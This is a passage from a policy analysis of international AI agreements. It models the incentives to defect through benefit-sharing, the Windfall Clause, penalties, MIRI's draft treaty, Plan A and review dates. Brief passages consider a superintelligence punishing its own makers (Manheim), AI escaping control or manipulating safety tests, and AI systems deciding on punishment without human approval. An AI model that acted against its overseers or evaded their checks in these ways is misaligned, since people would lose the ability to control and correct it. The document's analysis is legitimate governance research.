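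The treaties and Ecuador's offer were chosen because the value at stake changed, so they cannot show how often such agreements fail. Historians also have little to say about agreements that governments never tried to negotiate because they expected them to fail. Several things changed at once in each case, so none isolates the effect of a rise in T.

The cases count against the claim that a rise in the value of an agreement's subject is enough to break the agreement. Ukraine had strong reasons to defect and did not. Ecuador's offer failed mainly because almost nobody paid, and it would probably have failed even if the oil price had stayed constant.

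AI's value is rising much faster, however. The price of oil rose by less than half over the six years of Ecuador's offer, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year. A government facing a slow rise has time to renegotiate, as members of the Seabed Authority have had since 1994. Cheating is also easier to detect in most of these fields than in AI. Mining ships and oil wells are hard to hide, and CFCs leave traces in the air. Nuclear programmes have sometimes escaped inspectors for years, as Iraq's did before 1991, but they still need special materials and large plants, unlike improvements to AI algorithms.

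An agreement on AI may be easier in one respect, because it could start with the few countries able to build frontier systems, while protecting the ozone layer eventually required almost every country in the world.

Superintelligence has no substitute yet comparable to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. AI permitted under an agreement could supply some of the same benefits, such as new medicines, and sharing it might mean that countries wanting those benefits give up less by accepting restraint. Sharing it would do less for a government that wants military superiority, because a rival with access to the same systems would gain just as much from them.

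## Sharing benefits to reward restraint

Under benefit-sharing, parties to an agreement receive money, access to AI or a say in how it is controlled in return for restraint, and they lose these benefits if they break the agreement. This is meant to raise C, the payoff from mutual restraint, for any party that might otherwise defect.

### What there is to share

The widest survey of options for sharing AI's benefits is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It distinguishes the resources for building AI (such as computing power, data and trained staff), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government could trade for international agreements, adds security guarantees and "seats at the table",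 meaning influence over how companies and governments test, build and use frontier AI.

| What a party receives | Can the provider withdraw it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | The recipient may spend it on AI |
| Use of a model over the internet | At once | Misuse, and dependence on the provider |
| Computing power in the provider's data centres | At once | Training of forbidden models |
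| Chips, or a copy of a model | Hardly at all | A faster rival |
| A vote on building or using AI | Only by breaking the rules | Deadlock and leaks |

Shared benefits reward compliance only if they stop when compliance stops. A provider that runs a model in its own data centres can immediately cut off a country that breaks the agreement, but it cannot recall a copy of the model once another country has one. The power to cut off access also makes recipients nervous, because the provider could use it against a country that has complied. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services, and then have to accept the provider's policies to keep it.

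If governments expect the United States to pay them for slowing down, they may speed up first to strengthen their bargaining position. *Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges this risk. Negotiators could limit it by basing payments on each country's capability on a past date, though countries that had advanced since then would object.

### Paying for stability and paying for fairness

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts two reasons for sharing AI's benefits. The first is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should get some of the benefits. The second is a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, which roughly requires users of a country's genetic resources to pay for them.

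Only a deal that exchanges benefits for restraint directly affects the temptation to defect. A country with no prospect of building frontier AI gains nothing by defecting, so sharing benefits with it doesn't make the others more likely to comply. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues described the frontier states as mainly the United States and China, and named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might join them.

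Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are an intermediate case. They provide parts of the chip supply chain, and the United States has needed their help to enforce its export controls. Although none of them is likely to win a race alone, any could equip a defector. Paying them to withhold chips from defectors would lower T, the payoff from defecting alone, for everyone else.

There are other strong reasons to include the rest of the world. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier. This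 matters because falling prices may later put dangerous capabilities within reach of some of those states.

But the two purposes compete for money. A fund that paid everyone in the world equally would send about 17 percent of its money to China and 4 percent to the United States. That may be fair, but it would be an expensive way to keep those two governments in an agreement. A treaty would do better with separate budgets, one for states that could defect and one for everybody else.

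### The Windfall Clause

The best-known early proposal was about fairness. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

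In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion for that year. If the company puts the chance of such profits at 1 percent, the promise costs it about $650 million today, roughly 60 percent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. The promise is cheap because the windfall seems remote. It still seems remote, since 0.1 percent of world output is now more than $100 billion a year and Anthropic and OpenAI are both losing money.

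O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the objection that governments should tax such profits instead. They accept that taxation might be better, but reply that a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. Another worry is that a company will evade its promise. Careful drafting can close loopholes, but they concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a company determined to ignore it. OpenAI's history supports this worry. The company originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a nonprofit, and gave up the cap in 2025 as it sought more investment.

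The clause doesn't reward restraint, since a company that races recklessly and wins owes the same share as a careful one. It could still slow a race by making it less bad to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms cut safety to get ahead. Suppose a rival is so close that the leading firm accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, which makes its expected payoff half the prize. Suppose also that firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents. If every firm pledges 62.5 percent of the prize, the leader can choose full safety. It keeps 37.5 percent of the prize and values the donation at another 37.5 percent, so its expected payoff rises from 50 to 75 percent of the prize.

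Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous, because they gain more from the added safety. The result assumes that every firm joins and that the winner pays what it promised.

Gan gets a similar result with three competing laboratories. When the prize they compete for falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, they cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If the prize grows to three-quarters of the industry's value, they race as fast as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

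A rule for sharing the prize between states could in principle keep a pause stable even as the prize grows. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest can sustain a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner has to give the loser 30 percent of the prize, the same formulas put that threshold at about 0.3. With a share above 38 percent, the pause is stable however valuable the prize becomes, because the transfer grows with the prize.

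However, this works only if the rule also binds a state that has broken the agreement and won. If only compliant states have to share, each of two equal states expects to give as much as it receives, so C doesn't change. A defector still keeps everything, and the temptation to defect is as large as before. Rewarding compliance therefore requires either outside money or a way to collect from a defector that has already won.

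### How large the payment has to be

In the earlier repeated-game example, T starts at 5 and grows by 10 percent a period, C is 3, R is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Period 15 is the last in which a party does better by complying than by defecting. A payment that parties receive only while they comply raises C, which reduces the temptation to defect and increases the gain from cooperation that a defector gives up.

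A fixed payment of 1 raises C to 4 and the highest tolerable T from 21 to 31. Although the payment is a third of what the parties were getting from mutual restraint, T exceeds 31 within a few periods.

| Payment to each complying party | Last period in which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 1 in every period | 19 |
| 1 at first, growing 5% a period | 32 |
| 0.05 at first, growing 10% a period | None (compliance always pays) |

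The payment in the last row starts at only a twentieth of the fixed one, yet it sustains compliance indefinitely. A party that defects gives up all the payments it would have received later, and because they keep growing, the whole stream is worth 100 times the current payment. A payment of 1 percent of T is therefore enough to match T. In general, if T and the payment both grow at rate g, compliance pays in every period when

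payment / T ≥ 1 − δ(1 + g).

A less patient government, with a discount factor of 0.8, needs a payment of 12 percent of T, so the payment must start at 0.6 instead of 0.05. The 0.05 figure also depends on governments believing that the payments will keep growing. A patient government that expects them to stay at their current level needs a payment that starts at 0.5.

Payments that grow with the temptation to defect also leave no foreseeable date when defecting becomes worth more than complying. Such a date can keep cooperation from starting at all. Any fixed sum eventually becomes too small, so negotiators should set payments as a share of something that grows with AI's value.

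The timing of each payment also has a small effect, because a secret defector keeps collecting payments until someone notices. If parties receive the fixed payment at the start of each period, compliance is the more profitable choice only until period 18. Paying after inspectors have confirmed compliance restores the lost period.

### Who would pay

If one rival pays the other, the agreement may collapse sooner. Suppose two equal states are in the situation above, and one gives the other 1 per period. The recipient will comply until period 19. But the payer's C falls to 2, so it will defect after period 8, seven periods earlier than if it had paid nothing.

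A transfer between rivals helps when the payer has more to lose from a race. If the payer's C is 5 and the recipient's is 3, then without a transfer the payer would comply until period 22 and the recipient until period 15. A payment of 1 gives both a C of 4, so both comply until period 19.

Better still, the money could come from countries that cannot defect but would suffer in a catastrophe. They have good reason to pay, but just as much reason to let others pay instead, which was a large part of the problem with Ecuador's oil offer. A treaty could set each country's contribution by a formula, as the fund for replacing ozone-destroying chemicals did.

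Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to raise money from the AI industry. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or companies and states could contribute to a joint fund. A public body could also buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends abroad, so that payments rose and fell with the industry's profits. Voluntary giving has a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Payments to a strategic rival would be even harder to defend at home.

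A more basic difficulty is that a pause produces no new benefits to share. Parties that agree not to build superintelligence cannot pay each other from its profits, so the money must come from permitted AI or other wealth. For example, a 10 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter level, would raise almost $7 billion a year. That would be a large development fund but a small incentive for China, whose official military budget exceeds $200 billion.

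The revenue from permitted AI may also grow more slowly than the temptation to build forbidden AI, and a pause on new models would probably widen the gap. Payments that lag behind T can still prolong compliance. In the example, a payment that starts at 1 and grows half as fast as T keeps compliance worthwhile for 17 more periods than no payment would. A treaty could later add revenue from general taxation if the parties still wanted the agreement.

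### Sharing access without helping a rival catch up

Access to AI might be worth more to some governments than cash, but sharing it can also narrow the gap between competitors in a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which a state that is far behind has little reason to race until a gift of technology brings it close enough to have a chance of winning. The gift raises both C and T for that state, and it may raise T by more.

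The best approach is to share what AI produces but withhold the means to build it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to do this. The provider could offer narrow models for medicine or logistics, or general models one to three generations behind its best. It could monitor use and limit speed. It could also provide computing power for running existing models but not for training new ones. Each limit makes access safer but also less valuable as a reward. Wider access also gives thieves more opportunities to steal the model.

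Sharing everything might work better than sharing a little, at least among companies. If all the laboratories in Gan's model publish every discovery at once, none can get ahead. They slow to the pace that a common rule would set, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 6 percent. But even a short delay in publishing gives the discoverer a head start, and any private research restarts the race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications. An agreement that covered every country able to use the published research might avoid that problem, but it would have to detect private research everywhere.

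Military superiority is even harder to share, because a state loses it by giving its rival the same weapons. A government that wants superiority for its own sake may not accept anything its rivals can offer in exchange. But many governments want it mainly for security, and an agreement can provide some security directly by restraining their rivals too. States can also share defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, which can protect the recipient without making it much more dangerous to the provider. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Missile defences are poorly suited to sharing, because a country that can stop its rival's missiles can also attack with less fear of retaliation.

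### Promises that a stronger state could break

A state that stops its own AI programme in return for future benefits depends on the provider to deliver them. If the provider becomes much stronger in the meantime, it may have no reason to do so, which is the commitment problem Powell describes.

The risk that the provider will stop paying while still holding back its own AI adds little to the payment the recipient needs, because the recipient can respond by resuming its programme. But if there is a 10 percent chance in each period that the provider will pull so far ahead that it can stop paying without fear of any response, the growing payment has to start at about 0.55 instead of 0.05. A government that trusts the provider's intentions but doubts they will last might reasonably demand eleven times as much.

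A recipient can reduce the danger by giving up its programme in stages. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China halting its frontier work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. However, either side could then still break out quickly. The essay also suggests that money and access may not persuade a state to give up an advanced AI programme, and that the United States might have to offer power-sharing. This means benefits that change the balance of power, such as unmonitored access to the best models, offensive military technology or a veto over how the United States develops and uses AI.

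A veto is more reassuring than a promise of money because the recipient can use it before the provider becomes dominant. But a treaty clause alone is not enough, because a country that hosts all the chips and staff can ignore a vote it dislikes. Joint development addresses this by putting people and equipment from several countries in the same project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes such a project under a treaty, with influence and a share of the benefits for states that would otherwise be left out. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a similar collaborative and suggests, more speculatively, that legitimate access to powerful AI could reduce instability among competing states. Researchers from member states would also learn how to build such systems, and could take that knowledge home if the project broke up.

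### Showing that AI will not threaten other states' survival

The stronger state could instead try to make a narrower promise believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it gained the ability to do so. Such a promise would still let the United States build the AI, and is meant to keep a frightened rival from attacking first.

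Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that seems enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely means to respect other countries may lose office, or may think differently once dominance is possible.

These obstacles rule out some familiar ways of showing good faith. Spending money up front proves nothing, because an aggressive state would spend it too, having even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. A penalty for breaking a promise can work, but it has to be larger than the gain from domination. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be enough, since a dominant state needs other states' goodwill much less.

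A deposit could provide a larger penalty. The United States would place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest's most practical example is a large stock of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American users could run the chips remotely, so the United States would not need them back, and there would be no date after which it could safely break its promise. The host could seize or destroy the chips after an American attack. The United States might try to take them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the country it meant to attack at the same moment.

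The deposit has to grow for the same reason payments do. Patell and Guest suggest that it could increase with the American economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. Neither is certain to keep up with the gain from domination. Patell and Guest think governments today are far from accepting escrow, and they doubt that the United States should agree to it at present.

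They also examine ways to make an attack impossible instead of expensive. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A rival would need proof that these limits worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States had no secret systems without them. It would also need to trust that the AI would not invent another technology that the United States could use against it. Developers cannot yet reliably make models refuse harmful requests, so such a guarantee is a long way off.

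Weaker measures may still be useful because a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. It fears for its survival only if it believes that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States will use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival puts each of these at 50 percent, given the ones before it, and considers losing its independence ten times as bad as a preventive war. The overall probability is 12.5 percent, so it attacks. If diplomacy, congressional oversight and limits on American AI systems cut the third estimate to 30 percent, the overall probability falls to 7.5 percent, and the rival prefers to wait.

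As AI advances, the same measures may no longer be enough. If the rival later puts the first two estimates at 90 percent each, it will wait only if it thinks there is less than about a 12 percent chance that the United States would use its advantage in this way.

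## Penalties, permitted uses and review dates

Rewards for restraint raise C, the payoff from complying. A treaty can also lower T, the payoff from defecting alone, by punishing defectors. Or it can require less of its members, by leaving more AI legal or by binding them for a shorter time.

### Why a fixed limit gets harder to enforce

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but this may not show that treaties need little enforcement, as some scholars infer. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, suggested that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty can bring larger joint gains, but it also gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs harsher punishment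 to survive.

Downs and colleagues compared different treaties, but their reasoning also applies to a single AI treaty as it ages. Members give up little by complying with a cap on training in a year when hardly anyone could exceed it, and a great deal ten years later. The treaty becomes deeper without any change in its wording, so punishment that was harsh enough at signing may later be too weak.

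The repeated-game example in which T starts at 5 and grows by 10 percent a period shows how much harsher the penalty has to become. In this version, the other side also imposes a single penalty one period after a defection.

| Penalty for defecting | Last period in which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 10, with a 50 percent chance that the other side imposes it | 17 |
| 10, for certain | 18 |
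| Half of T, for certain | 21 |
| At least 1.12 times T, for certain | None (compliance always pays) |

A single penalty has to exceed T to deter defection indefinitely. Permanent sanctions that grow as fast as T could start at about 1 percent of T per period, much like the growing payments in the discussion of rewards. But sanctions usually also hurt the country that imposes them, and it would have to accept that harm for as long as they lasted.

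### Trade threats

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", through tighter trade restrictions, so that China agrees to a deal that binds both countries.

A threat of this kind penalizes China for staying outside an agreement, not for cheating on one. The same restrictions could also penalize cheating, provided the United States lifts them while China complies. If they stay in place regardless, China gains nothing by complying.

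A penalty based on ordinary trade is unlikely to grow as fast as the value of AI. The United States bought about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, equal to a little over 2 percent of China's output. Losing those sales would hurt China, but the loss would not grow as AI became more powerful. Denying China advanced chips is more promising, since chips gain value along with AI, but that penalty shrinks as China learns to make its own.

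Recent American policy also gives China reason to doubt that the United States would carry out a threat. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting a trade truce. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By December it had approved a more capable chip. Cutting off these sales would now cost both the Treasury and the chipmakers money.

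China can also retaliate. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, it controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and placed export controls on them in 2025. The paper adds that Chinese exporters rerouted their supply chains around earlier American tariffs. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said that American technology controls could move toward deal-making or firm enforcement, but that a middle path was more likely than either.

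A president who believed that a violation might kill everyone would probably accept losses that no president accepts over espionage. China would have to believe that too, and keep believing it through several changes of president.

### Penalties that grow with the prize

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a penalty that would grow automatically with the gains from defecting. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains by defecting should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence that the defector builds would enforce the penalty. It would probably learn of the agreement from its training data, and if it shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward its makers, or might even punish them. Manheim argues that if it did not share those ideas, its makers would have been foolish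 to build it.

Suppose such a system would take away the defector's whole gain and then impose a loss of the same size. A defector that weighs only these possible gains and losses holds back if it sees at least a 50 percent chance of being penalized this way. Unlike the threshold for a tariff, this one stays at 50 percent however large the gain becomes.

The proposal may not work if an AI simply obeys whoever runs it. Manheim considers such an AI possible but thinks it would be disastrous for its makers, because they could not trust a system that ignores widely shared commitments. A government might disagree, since most armies would want an obedient system. A defector also controls its AI's training and can try to remove any inclination to punish defectors. The proposal requires almost no resources, so it may be worth adopting even if it deters only a few defectors, but no agreement should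 depend on it.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, relies on a more physical penalty. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and a country would lose more the more computing power it had.

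Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, but its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the victim of a defection probably would not destroy the defector's data centres. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. To prevent a quick rebuild, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, and it would expect the same in return, so both countries could lose most of their physical economies. Even then, the United States might have copied its best model to safety and kept its lead.

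In Gan's model, similarly, a victim would rather let the cheat win than join a dangerous race. Here the threat of punishment becomes less credible as economies come to depend on what the punishment would destroy. Forethought suggests handing the decision to punish to highly reliable AI systems that would act without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but mistakes would be catastrophic. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one in a decade.

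### What stays legal

An agreement can reduce the need for punishment by forbidding less. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty meant to preserve most present uses of AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

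| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a standard AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use current AI, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

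The upper limit is about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Companies could keep selling the models they had, but they could not train larger successors to today's best models.

How much value that preserves depends on how quickly people find new uses for old models. In the earlier illustration, the value of AI use doubled every year if development continued and grew by 50 percent a year without new frontier models. At those rates, permitted AI would supply 75 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the first year and 42 percent in the third. MIRI's restrictions on research would also slow improvements to existing models. If that cut growth to 30 percent a year, the shares would be 65 and 27 percent.

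Permitted AI lowers the temptation to cheat only when it provides something a defector wanted from forbidden AI. It can do this for new medicines but not for military superiority. Suppose a country gets 5 from defecting (T) and 3 from cooperating (C), and part of T comes from new medicines. If specialised systems allowed by the treaty can find medicines worth 1, C rises to 4. T stays at 5 because a defector gains nothing by discovering the same medicines again, so the temptation (T − C) falls from 2 to 1.

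The main objection is that the chips and data centres that run permitted AI also make a breakout easier. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with data centres full of chips might build superintelligence quickly if it abandoned the agreement. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal still lets countries keep the chips, to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and relies on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

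The research ban limits this danger, as the 16-chip allowance shows. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size needs two years to train one model at the upper limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in less than three months. Some advances are larger, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself was equivalent to about two years of progress.

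Research on algorithms is harder to inspect than chips, but Scher and colleagues note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes interviews and whistleblower protection practical. However, researchers can also ask permitted AI for help, so the number of human experts is a less reliable guide to what a secret project could do.

### Plan A's timetable

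MIRI's draft would last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends Plan A, which has a timetable, but does not predict that governments will follow it. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The two countries pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

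Under the plan, AI development continues slowly between the deal and the pause. The plan's website, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes public AI research and dozens of companies catching up with the frontier. According to the forum post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, one reason not to pause forever is that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades. The longer it lasted, the greater the risk that a secret project would succeed.

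Plan A gives up much less than a permanent pause. In their introduction to a podcast interview about it, Rodriguez and Cox mention economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would have little reason to abandon such a deal for growth, though mass unemployment could turn voters against it.

The drawback of Plan A is that it leaves less time to respond to an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement. The plan restrains software while computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes such a burst about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

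Gan's model is too pessimistic about Plan A in one respect. In its main example, computing power doubles every six months and cooperation ends in month 18.9. Under Forethought's reading of the plan, computing power grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, which at the midpoint means doubling about every 18 months. At that rate the window would shrink a third as fast, and cooperation would last nearly five years. But Gan assumes the window starts at 12 months. If Forethought is right about 2033, the window would already be only days long when the pause began.

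Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later reverse the freeze by building data centres, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres that had become enormously valuable. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily, and that smaller models may be harder to understand than large ones that reason in plain language.

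### Expiry dates and escape clauses

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, argues that states unsure how a treaty's benefits will turn out prefer a trial period followed by renegotiation, unless renegotiation is too burdensome. Its main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted the treaty to be permanent, but countries such as Italy and West Germany feared binding themselves forever to terms that might turn out badly. They compromised on a 25-year term, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

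The future of AI is at least as uncertain as that of nuclear power was in 1968, so a limited term could persuade states to sign an agreement they would never accept permanently. A known end date can make cooperation break down, as the repeated games showed, but only if both sides expect a race to follow.

Take the last period of an agreement between two states, again with C = 3, R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Renewal brings lasting restraint, failure to renew brings a race, and cheating now rules out renewal. A state then complies if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least

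(T − C)/18.

The state needs at least an 11 percent chance when T = 5, 39 percent when T = 10, 67 percent when T = 15, and certainty when T = 21. An expiry date that does little harm when the temptation is small can destroy the agreement once the temptation is large.

A review can lower the temptation by changing the terms. If the parties loosen a limit just enough to raise C from 3 to 4, they gain four more periods of compliance, the same as from a fixed payment of 1. A second increase of the same size adds only three periods, and a third adds two, because T keeps compounding.

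*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement should end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties it surveys sets criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension. The parties used the extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

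Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used for training. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, misuse and social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal will spend the final years preparing to speed up. Companies would also work to satisfy the wording of the conditions, regardless of what the conditions were meant to achieve.

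A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

A right to withdraw gives a worried government an alternative to cheating in secret. A notice period gives its rivals time to respond, but only if inspections continue until the period ends. Otherwise a state could announce its withdrawal, expel the inspectors and begin training the next day. Finke would omit the exit clause if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

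### Sign early or wait for a scare

If the temptation grows every year, governments should find it easiest to agree now. Dickens makes a similar argument, based on industry's likely resistance to a later pause. Scher and colleagues also want early action, but mostly for reasons other than the weaker temptation today. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting risks training a dangerous one by accident. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, an agreement has to restrict using it as well as training new ones. That requires more intrusive inspections and leaves less AI that people may legally use. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities.

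Lifland adds that an early American pause in AI research would show China that the United States is serious. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so an American pause alone would not be enough.

Others think governments will sign only when they are frightened. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A Townhall commentary (2026) argues that the talks produced nothing because there was no leverage, and that there is leverage now. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Scher and colleagues partly agree, writing that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development.

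Countries might also agree to restrain AI because they fear war rather than an accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company is building AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then sign an agreement that mostly involves monitoring the United States, perhaps with benefits for China in return. The United States would be giving up its lead when it was most valuable, so it would have a strong reason to cheat if the threat of war faded.

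Fear mainly helps persuade governments to sign, whereas compliance depends more on low stakes. RAND's European exercises also suggest that negotiations need to start before a crisis. The best compromise is probably to do the time-consuming work now, before governments are willing to stop. MIRI's staged version takes this approach, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

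### Agreed warning signs

Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on when to slow or stop AI development. The United States and China would need to agree only on a few disasters that neither wants, such as AI that copies itself beyond human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They would not have to settle how fast AI should develop, or share values on surveillance or censorship.

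They would then choose indicators that appear before those disasters. Wagman suggests rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. When the indicators showed danger growing faster than safeguards were improving, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

Governments would give up little at the start, so they could sign the plan while the stakes are low. Restraint that required larger sacrifices would begin only when there was more reason for fear. Wagman calls for enforceable brakes. Making these brakes automatic would go further, and would prevent a government from reopening the whole bargain whenever an indicator crossed its limit.

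The AI companies' safety frameworks worked in a similar way, and Anthropic retreated from its own partly because tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Rival governments would have even more to argue about, and either could accuse the other of manipulating the results. A treaty would at least remove one of the companies' reasons for retreating, because it would bind their competitors too.

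Simple indicators, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, are harder to dispute but are weaker measures of danger. Governments could use them to trigger an early, mild restriction, perhaps a few weeks' delay with inspectors present, and save the more contested indicators for a full pause. Obeying the mild restriction would show that the procedures work, but it would be much weaker evidence that either government would obey when stopping meant giving up a decisive lead.
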